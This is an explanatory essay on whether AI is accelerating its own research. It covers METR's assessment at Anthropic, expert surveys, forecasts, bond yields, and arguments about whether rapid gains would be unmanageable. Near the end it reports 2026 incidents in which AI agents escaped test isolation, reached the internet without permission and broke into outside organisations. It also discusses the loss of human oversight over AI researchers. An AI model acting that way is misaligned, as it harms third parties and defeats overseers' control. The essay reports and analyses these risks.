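In one such model, research output depends on code and on other work, each can partly make up for a shortage of the other, and coding's share of the total is *s*. Eight times as much code multiplies output by 8 to the power of *s*. Output therefore rises to 2.8 times its previous level if coding's share is a half, 2 times if it is a third, and only 1.5 times if it is a fifth. These figures fall if the extra code is longer than it needs to be or solves less important problems. Kwa's conclusion may be right, but a count of lines doesn't measure the quality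 of the code or how much research depends on it.

Outside AI companies, the gap between activity and results is large. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. AI researchers might do better at turning code into results, since they can use a tool the day they finish it. But at Anthropic, engineers now produce code faster than colleagues can review it, and staff come up with more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

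Staff estimates of their own productivity gains from AI have risen faster than any measure of results. In Anthropic's March poll, the median estimate was a fourfold gain. By October, staff using the company's best internal model estimated a gain of about twelvefold, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, because staff gave them little thought and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

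METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in its May review of one of the company's risk reports, objecting to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions. It is hard to estimate how long a month's work would have taken without AI, and harder when nobody has worked without it for a year.

Yet the employees may be roughly right about their own tasks, because a large speedup on some tasks can produce a much smaller speedup in research as a whole. Suppose 60 per cent of the time in a research project goes to work that AI makes twelve times as fast, and the other 40 per cent is spent waiting for experiments to finish. The project then takes 45 per cent as long as before, which makes it about 2.2 times as fast.

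### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on research as a whole is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

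METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

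That confidence interval does not cover every source of uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. To explain the lower figure for all companies, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

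The result also depends on three unreleased models in METR's data, whose training finished between July and October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that anyone looking only at released models could have seen a single jump with Mythos and no other change of pace. Anthropic's estimate was at least 1.5 in the document for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it added newer models.

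Epoch's index for the industry, by contrast, rose at an almost constant pace from late 2024 to September 2026. Both findings can be correct, because Epoch tracks the best released model from any company. Its index would not show a company catching up with its competitors or holding back a better model. If the acceleration at Anthropic is real and other companies are accelerating too, Epoch's index should start to rise faster as they release their newer models.

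METR is confident that Anthropic's training runs did not simply start growing faster. It estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but calls this figure very uncertain. If it is right, progress would be running at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, compared with 1.9 times with it. METR thinks that other factors probably mattered more than AI when the acceleration began in late 2025, and those factors might still be contributing more than it estimates.

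METR could not compare Anthropic with an identical company that did not use AI. Instead, it looked for other causes of the speed-up and judged how much they could explain, and readers cannot check that judgement. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report and took out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR admits that both it and Anthropic's researchers are unsure how to interpret much of what they saw. But METR was free to publish its main conclusions and had no obvious interest in making Anthropic's progress look fast. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration.

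The benchmarks are another weakness. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers easily checked tasks, which could exaggerate the real improvement. AI may be speeding up progress on such tasks more than on anything else. METR also warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, OpenAI's models have not become noticeably better at the work that matters most for the feedback loop, even though their benchmark scores have risen. His reading does not directly contradict METR's finding, because it concerns a different company and earlier models, and because AI can save researchers a lot of time before it can finish their tasks. But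 if the loop were getting stronger, we would expect scores on real research tasks to rise, so OpenAI's next results are worth checking against his objection.

METR's interviews with researchers suggest that AI self-improvement still depends mainly on people. The researchers said they used AI mostly as an assistant and that it rarely made fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that these would soon matter more. METR saw no evidence of a shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next twelve months. It has little confidence in that conclusion because it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

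### From faster progress to self-sustaining acceleration

AI clearly helps researchers a great deal with coding, running experiments and optimising anything they can measure. METR's assessment makes it likely, though far from certain, that this help has sped up progress at one leading company. Nobody has shown that the pace will keep rising, or that it would keep rising without more chips and staff.

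A single doubling of the rate of progress is compatible with very different futures. If Anthropic continues at twice its old pace, its growth will be faster but just as steady. Self-sustaining acceleration would also require the company's other inputs to have stayed fixed, and they did not. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the change, but the ordinary growth of computing power contributed to progress both before and after the change. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September that the feedback was too weak to sustain itself. METR's result alone cannot overturn that estimate, because it measures how fast the models improved, not how much each improvement added to research.

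AI companies could collect the missing numbers. Cunningham and colleagues ask for three in particular: how fast the efficiency of the companies' algorithms is growing, how their research spending divides among staff, data, experiments and running AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produced. The efficiency figures would replace guesses that now range from threefold to tenfold a year, and the spending figures would show whether a company's research is speeding up because it is spending more. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

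When a company finishes a new model, it could also run an experiment that outsiders cannot, by giving the model to half of its research teams, chosen at random, while the others keep the previous one for a month. Few people would refuse to take part, since everyone would still have AI, and the difference between the teams would show how much more the new model adds to research than the previous one. Instead of counting lines of code, the company could have senior researchers judge the teams' results without knowing which model each team had used. A month may be too short for some projects, and because teams share ideas, the measured difference would be smaller than the real one. Repeating the comparison with each new model would show whether the gains were growing.

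## Expert surveys, forecasts and interest rates

Until AI companies publish better measurements, the forecasts of well-informed people may be the best substitute, although these vary considerably with who is asked and how the question is worded. Interest rates offer a check on the forecasts, because investors who expected explosive growth would have less reason to lend money for decades at low rates.

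### Researchers' odds on an explosion

The largest survey to ask directly about an intelligence explosion is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). AI Impacts emailed nearly everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, offered them $50 to take part, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 per cent. About 300 respondents considered the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. They rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct.

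| Answer | Share of 299 respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

If everyone's true estimate was in the middle of their band, the average was about 44 per cent. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) reports in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* that 53 per cent of respondents thought an explosion at least 50 per cent likely. That figure includes everyone in the middle band, some of whom may have meant 45 per cent. The summary also leaves out the question's condition, which was that AI does nearly all research. A researcher could accept the argument and still doubt that this will ever happen.

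Another group of respondents was told to assume that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people. They were asked how likely it was that technological progress would then become dramatically faster, for example tenfold. Their median estimates were 20 per cent within two years and 80 per cent within thirty. So the typical researcher expected a dramatic speed-up but doubted that it would come within two years. If the pace rose tenfold steadily over thirty years, it would double about every nine years.

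AI Impacts published the next edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but collected the answers in December 2024, before most of the progress in AI coding. According to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), only 10 per cent of those invited replied. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. These figures concern when human-level AI will arrive, not whether progress will accelerate sharply afterwards.

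When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098, compared with 2042 when it asked about every task. These answers are hard to reconcile, because machines that could do every task could also do every job. The change in wording moved the date by 56 years, about three times as much as eight years of AI progress had.

Wording does not always matter this much. AI Impacts notes in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that four versions of a question about human extinction or similarly bad outcomes got similar answers in 2023, with a median of 5 per cent for three versions and 10 per cent for the other. People may answer more consistently about a risk they have often heard discussed than about a date they have never tried to work out.

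In October 2026 the news site Cybernews ran a smaller survey, which asked 103 researchers about recursive self-improvement. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26 per cent thought it already existed and 3 per cent thought it would never happen. The survey defined it as a system that helps to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human intervention. Whether current AI qualifies depends on what counts as "little", so researchers who gave different answers may have agreed about what AI can do.

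### Laboratory and university researchers

Surveys of published researchers probably include too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven employees and four former employees of such companies, and nine academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, though technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews.

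Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through steady improvements. Academics were more divided, and several thought automation would require conceptual breakthroughs. One PhD student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change a field, partly because even experts cannot tell in advance which ideas will.

The company researchers may know something the academics do not. One interviewee said that people inside the laboratories had seen several rounds of objections proved wrong. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies have an incentive to impress investors. Academics have the opposite incentive, since some feared that talking about an intelligence explosion would make them look like cranks or lose them funding. The interviews can't show which group is closer to the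 truth.

The sample is also skewed towards people who take the subject seriously. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and 25 took part, ten of whom came through personal contacts and recommendations, including contacts from an AI safety training programme. The definition they gave participants also makes agreement easier, because it describes an intelligence explosion as a self-sustaining process that produces *exponential* growth in AI capabilities. A participant who took this literally could expect an "explosion" without expecting the growth rate to rise.

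### Odds on a tripled pace

In a pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked a more precise question. They asked for the probability that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029 (METR 2025). They measured progress by "effective compute", which combines extra computing power with better algorithms. If a model is trained with twice the computing power, using algorithms that need half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute rises fourfold.

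For the pace to count as tripled, effective compute had to grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If it had grown tenfold a year, for instance, it would have grown a millionfold over those six years. Matching that in two years would take thousandfold growth each year.

The eight experts on AI forecasting gave a median probability of 20 per cent. The ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in general forecasting competitions, gave 8 per cent. When told to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the experts raised their median to 20.5 per cent and the superforecasters raised theirs to 18 per cent. Evidence that AI can do long research projects would therefore remove most of their disagreement about speed.

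Experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of Covid. The experts' median was above 18 per cent for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. Both groups gave higher estimates when supposing a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but they still disagreed. The experts generally took a tripling to mean that AI had reached human level. The superforecasters were less sure of that, and expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit the effects.

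With so few forecasters, one person changing their mind could noticeably move a median, and METR calls the results only suggestive. The question also includes growth in computing power, so a tripling would not prove that the acceleration was self-sustaining. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but that is less than a tripling, and METR measured it using benchmark scores instead of effective compute.

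### Forecasts that were too slow or too fast

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a larger panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on the institute's survey from April and May 2026, reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming the panel does agree, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The definition required AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

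The panel's short-range forecasts have often underestimated the pace of AI progress. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would complete 3.4-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. The best system's figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and on 8 May METR added a system that reached 3.1 hours. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after that survey closed.

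People who expect rapid progress have done better on some of these questions. Epoch AI reviewed a survey about AI progress in 2025 in which half the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030. The respondents' median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. This is some reason to take their other views seriously, but a benchmark score a year ahead is much easier to predict than whether a feedback loop will sustain itself.

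The best-known forecast to overestimate the pace of progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding at a leading company in early 2027, and superintelligence follows within about a year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues presented it as one plausible path, and several of them thought a later date more likely. When the project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. At that pace, the coding milestone would slip by about a year, to the spring of 2028. In April 2026 the project moved its forecasts earlier again, after concluding that AI time horizons were doubling every four months or so.

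An error of a year would be small for a forecast of this kind, and Good and Vinge missed by far more. But the scenario's boldest prediction is that progress will become much faster once AI does the research, and the results for 2025 provide little evidence for or against it.

Some forecasts are hard to grade because of what forecasters were asked. In an earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI. The average answer was 23 per cent. The institute at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected that description. A forecaster certain that progress would be slow could also have answered 23 per cent, if they expected that share of the panel to misjudge it.

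### What interest rates imply

Unlike survey respondents, investors lose money if they are wrong. In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) to test whether investors expect AI to transform the world. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer or dead in the future, so borrowers have to offer higher returns to attract savings. Real rates should therefore rise whether investors expect AI to bring great wealth or disaster, while share prices depend on which companies profit.

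The standard formula is:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth rate of people's spending. ρ (rho) is the rate at which they discount the future, partly because they may not live to see it. σ (sigma) measures how willing they are to shift spending from one year to another. It is a different elasticity from the one in the models of research. If ρ is 1 per cent, g is 2 per cent and σ is 1, the real rate is 3 per cent. If everyone expected growth of 30 per cent a year instead, the real rate would be 31 per cent. If expected growth stayed at 2 per cent but everyone believed there was a 2 per cent annual risk of human extinction, ρ would rise to 3 per cent and the real rate to 5 per cent.

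Few investors would be certain of an explosion, though, and uncertainty makes the effect much smaller. Suppose explosive growth of 30 per cent a year might begin in ten years, and would otherwise never happen. With the same values of ρ and σ, the real rate on a thirty-year loan would be:

| Probability of explosive growth | Thirty-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
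| 90% | 11% |
| 100% | 21% |

If the explosion happened, people would be more than 200 times as rich after thirty years, so a repayment of $100 would hardly matter to them. Lenders would therefore value the loan almost entirely for the case without an explosion. A 20 per cent chance of an explosion makes the repayment worth about 20 per cent less today, which adds less than one percentage point a year to the interest rate over thirty years. Real rates can show that investors do not think an explosion is almost certain, but they are a poor way to tell a 20 per cent chance from none.

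At the start of 2023, thirty-year inflation-linked US government bonds paid a real return of about 1.5 per cent. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within thirty years. By 2025 the return had risen to about 2.5 per cent. In the example above, a rise of one percentage point would correspond to the probability of an explosion rising from zero to about one in four. But central banks had also raised interest rates to fight inflation, and governments were borrowing heavily, which can explain the rise without any expectation of an explosion.

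*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examines American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, this means investors became less optimistic about growth or saw extreme outcomes as less likely. The result counts against the idea that each release convinced investors an explosion was coming. However, prices respond only to surprises, so yields could also fall because a new AI model was less impressive than investors had expected. The study also covers a limited number of releases, and other economic news moved bond prices during the same weeks.

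### Why markets might miss it

Markets may be slow to respond to an unfamiliar idea. An investor who expected an explosion could profit by betting against long-term bonds, even if money became worthless afterwards. If the real rate on a thirty-year bond that pays everything at the end rose from 2.5 to 3.5 per cent, its price would fall by about a quarter. But the bet pays off only if other investors change their minds in time. Someone who bet too early could run out of money before then. And if only a few investors expect an explosion, they may not have enough money to move the price of government bonds.

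The formula also treats everyone as sharing in the growth. A worker who expects AI to make the economy boom but eliminate her own job has more reason to save. If enough people feared this, real rates could fall even though they expected explosive growth.

Interest rates can also rise because companies borrow to build AI data centres, which increases competition for savings whether or not their models ever improve themselves. Comparing rates on loans of different lengths may help to separate this effect from belief in a coming explosion. Heavy borrowing today should raise rates on both five-year and thirty-year loans, while belief in an explosion ten years from now should mainly raise the rate on the later years of long loans.

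## Whether rapid gains would be unmanageable

Growth models, forecasts and interest rates all concern how fast AI might improve. The singularity claim goes further and holds that people could not manage the result. Authors seldom spell out how the one leads to the other, but the argument seems to need four premises:

1. AI capabilities will grow much faster than they do now.
2. The dangers will grow along with them.
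3. People's capacity to respond will grow more slowly than the dangers.
4. Nobody will be able, or willing, to slow the process down.

If all four stay true for long enough, the dangers outgrow every response. How long that takes depends on the starting point. Suppose defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks start out eight times as strong as they need to be. If the attacks grow eightfold a year and the defences only double, the margin shrinks by three quarters every year and disappears after eighteen months. But if AI progress levels off after one year, the defences are still twice as strong as they need to be.

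The word "unmanageable" also covers several situations. A problem is hard to manage if success takes unusual effort, money or luck. It goes unmanaged if people have the means to deal with it and don't use them. It is unmanageable only if nothing anyone could do would keep it under control. The fourth premise confuses the last two, because it doesn't distinguish a process that nobody *can* slow from one that nobody *will* slow. The harm may be the same either way, but a better policy could have prevented it only in the second case.

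### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. To convey the pace, the paper compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. On that timeline, people walk on the moon in mid-1929, and the first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis, which lasted 13 days in 1962, is over in 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

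If people also thought, argued and voted ten times as fast, history would run the same course in less time. Trouble arises because some things don't speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second version, in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions have fixed schedules too. In 2020, the American drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly in part because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

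The thought experiment illustrates the third premise but also assumes it, since the people in the story get no help from the technology that is speeding everything else up. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers might help significantly, but they expect human brains and institutions' schedules to remain the limit. They also expect uneven progress, with mathematics and computer science far ahead of drug development and particle physics, which depend on slow or expensive experiments. A decade with a century's worth of mathematics and perhaps twenty years' worth of medicine would be strange, but easier to live through than the compressed twentieth century. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim that fast progress is worse overall than slow progress.

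In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord doubts that AI progress will head towards infinity, but he thinks recursive self-improvement might be extremely dangerous and gives four reasons. It would probably speed up the creation of risks more than the work of reducing them. A single AI system with bad aims could corrupt all its successors. Larger jumps between successive models would leave society no chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems. A rival a few months behind would be further behind in ability, making it more likely that the winner takes everything. None of these dangers depends on a mathematical singularity or even a rising growth rate, since a steady tenfold speed-up would increase all four.

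### From speed to danger

The fullest case for the whole argument is in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and 19 colleagues published in September 2026. Some of them are building the systems they warn about, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that all of them wrote in a personal capacity.

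On the first premise, Chan and colleagues calculate how much faster progress could become once AI does all AI research. They use estimates of the return to research in three areas of AI, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. On average, these imply that each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

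For two of the three areas, however, the uncertainty range extends below 1, where progress would slow down. The averages also imply that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, although economists who use Jones's equation usually assume that it at most doubles the rate. With that cap and the same return to research, the tenfold point comes after just under two years. The bigger assumptions are that AI can do all of the research and that neither chips nor data limit progress.

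The second premise is true only in a loose sense, because danger does not rise in proportion to ability. An AI system that can explain nine of the ten steps in making a dangerous virus may be almost harmless until it can also explain the tenth. Getting better at chess or proofs adds no danger of this kind. Faster progress matters because it brings such thresholds sooner and closer together, and may bring them in a bad order. Chan and colleagues worry, for example, about models with dangerous biological skills arriving before adequate safeguards against misuse. Progress can also reduce danger, because people tend to spend more on safety as they grow richer. MacAskill and Moorhouse count this among the benefits that society could capture early.

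Chan and colleagues group the dangers into three categories. The first is that risks could outgrow society's ability to steer and adapt, which is also the third premise.

The second is loss of oversight. OpenAI can generate roughly ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and in one test AI systems used about half a million on work that would take a researcher a day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, as long as expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems. Even at the bottom of that range, a company with 2,000 people checking the work would have one person for every thousand AI researchers. The company could use AI to check AI, but Chan and colleagues say that doing so reliably is an unsolved problem and that recent systems have become harder to oversee.

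The third danger is that an intelligence explosion could destroy the checks that people and countries place on one another. A small lead matters more when growth is super-exponential. If two countries follow the same growth path a year apart, and their economies double every year, the leader is always twice as large. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an economy that grows as e^(*t*²), where *t* is the time in years. The leader is then 20 times as large after one year and about 150 times as large after two.

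Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who can desert them. With AI, a ruler could replace them with machines that follow orders, and would then need far fewer supporters. This is a serious danger, but it is poor evidence for the singularity claim, because most people would lose control to the ruler rather than to a process that no one could manage.

### A rule that takes two years

Suppose a government needs 24 months to write a rule and bring it into force. Some measures of AI ability have recently doubled about every four months. The table shows how much such a measure would rise before the rule took effect, at that pace and at twice that pace, and how much it would rise if the government needed only 12 months.

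| Doubling time | Growth during a 24-month process | Growth during a 12-month process |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 doublings, or 64-fold | 3 doublings, or 8-fold |
| 2 months | 12 doublings, or 4,096-fold | 6 doublings, or 64-fold |

When progress becomes twice as fast, the same government delay does 64 times as much harm, but halving the delay brings the harm back to its original level. To keep up with a tenfold acceleration, a government would have to do two years' work in about ten weeks. That would be very difficult for a legislature but fairly ordinary for an emergency agency that already has the powers it needs.

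The 4,096-fold figure overstates the practical problem. It describes a score, such as METR's time horizon, and a system that handles tasks 4,096 times as long need not do 4,096 times as much harm. Companies and public bodies also take years to adopt what the newest systems can do. In addition, officials can write rules that don't depend on a particular level of ability. A law that requires developers to test every new model for help with biological weapons applies just as well to a model 64 times better than the one its drafters had in mind. It would go out of date only if the tests stopped working or the danger came from something they didn't cover.

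### How fast institutions respond

The European Union's AI Act is the best-known attempt to regulate AI, and it has been slow to take effect. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before the release of ChatGPT, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its main duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. A later law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026 and postponed some of these duties to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The first group will therefore apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act.

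European lawmakers chose to add the last part of that wait by voting to postpone a date already in the statute, so the delay is an example of a problem going unmanaged. They can move faster when they agree. While the original bill was still under negotiation, they added duties for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. The Omnibus also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, little more than four months after the law took effect.

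Companies respond much faster than legislatures, at least to incidents they notice. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work in isolation on cybersecurity tests. Many coordinated, reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two other cases came to light within the next few months.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When it came to light |
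|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July |
| Claude models breach three organisations | during tests going back to April | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July |
| An OpenAI agent gets past internet restrictions during training | 20 September | OpenAI had reported it by 25 September |

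The dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and from reports by Anadolu Agency and the Press Trust of India. The lags range from a few days to more than three months. At a doubling time of four months, a one-week delay hardly matters, but a three-month delay spans most of a doubling. If the pace were ten times as fast, three months would span more than seven doublings.

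The table includes only incidents that somebody found, so it probably makes detection look faster than it is. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm. The backlog is still hard to manage, because investigators have to find the few serious cases among thousands of trivial ones. Faster progress would bring new models before they had finished investigating the old ones.

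Slow change does not guarantee a good response either. In his 2009 article "Engels' Pause", the economic historian Robert Allen used that name for a period in early industrial Britain when output grew but wages barely did. He estimated that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 per cent. Wages then rose faster than output until 1900. Historians dispute the wage figures, and Gregory Clark's series shows workers gaining earlier.

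If Allen is right, most British workers waited two generations for a fair share of growth that averaged well under 1 per cent a year. Parliament appointed the first factory inspectors in 1833, more than sixty years after Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford. These delays happened because employers had the vote and workers did not, and because new machines made capital scarce and labour plentiful, not because change was too fast. The case is evidence against the idea that people will adapt if they have enough time. It also suggests that speed is only part of the problem, because slowing down AI would not by itself decide who gains from it.

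### Help from AI and from slow adoption

The third premise is that the response will grow more slowly than the danger. Whether it does depends on what the response consists of. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both mostly software, so AI can speed up both. Chan and colleagues contrast this with disease. AI could help to design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus copies and spreads itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it into each recipient.

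Even in cybersecurity, defenders are slower than attackers if they depend on people. An attacker needs only one weakness and can use it at once. A hospital that learns of the same weakness may have to wait for its supplier to write a patch, test it on old equipment and find a night when it can switch the system off. AI can cut the time needed to write the patch to minutes while the other steps take as long as before. Critics who use the bottleneck argument from the growth models to doubt that research would speed up explosively must also apply it to the response.

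Chan and colleagues list several reasons the outcome could be milder than they fear. AI may become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything, which would give people time. Even a generally superhuman system would have to wait for experiments, build supply chains and comply with the law. AI might speed up research on safety as well as on capabilities. If knowledge of how to build the best systems spreads quickly, no one may be able to keep a decisive lead. All of these are plausible, and Chan and colleagues do not assign them probabilities.

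Narayanan and Kapoor rely on another source of time, the slow spread of AI through the economy. They argue that governments should use that time to build resilience, the ability to absorb harm whatever its source. Better software security and stocks of medical equipment, for example, would help against an attack whether or not it used AI, and neither requires predicting which model will cause harm. This is good advice if the gains turn out to be slow, and most of it would still apply if they were fast.

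Slow adoption protects people only from dangers that depend on widespread use, such as the loss of jobs. For other dangers, the fastest adopter matters more than the average one. A criminal group could use a new system in its first week even if 95 per cent of firms took ten years to use it well. Slow adoption elsewhere would not delay automated research inside AI companies either.

Some people who expect very capable AI argue that the only thing to work on now is making it trustworthy, because it will then solve the problems it creates. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is right only for some problems. For example, there is little point in spending ten years searching by hand for a drug that AI will find in a month. Other problems may arrive before AI is capable enough to help. A group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control the more capable systems that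 came later. Some agreements are also possible only in advance. Rival countries might agree to share the benefits of advanced AI while none of them knows who will be ahead, but refuse once one of them is ahead.

These examples make a strong case for preparing early. They do not show that the response must come too late, because they concern specific problems that people can already name and could start working on now.

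### Who could slow it down

AI systems run on chips in data centers that use a great deal of electricity, and people own the data centers, sell the power and grant the permits. Cunningham and colleagues point out that shortages of power or capital could slow the growth of computing, and that politics and regulation could substantially slow the use of AI even if the technical conditions for self-sustaining acceleration were in place. Self-improvement through software alone would not need new chips, but it would still depend on existing ones, which their owners could switch off.

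Scientists have stopped promising research before. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter safety precautions for riskier experiments. The American government issued guidelines in June 1976.

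The pause succeeded under favourable conditions. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public grants, and no company had yet been founded to exploit the technique. The scientists were also asking for a pause of months, and gave up little by waiting. AI also has few leading developers, but they are companies with investors and rivals, and a delay could cost them billions of dollars.

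OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some work in 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had stopped one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the same month, says the company halted cybersecurity tests by outside partners and paused its riskier training for several weeks. After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, Stan reports. It also shelved a model it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters.

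These decisions refute the strongest version of the fourth premise, that competition makes it impossible for a leading company to stop. They are weaker evidence that companies would stop in time. Each pause followed an incident, the pauses of known length lasted only weeks, and the companies decided when to start again. If the July attack had done irreversible damage, a pause in August would have come too late to prevent it.

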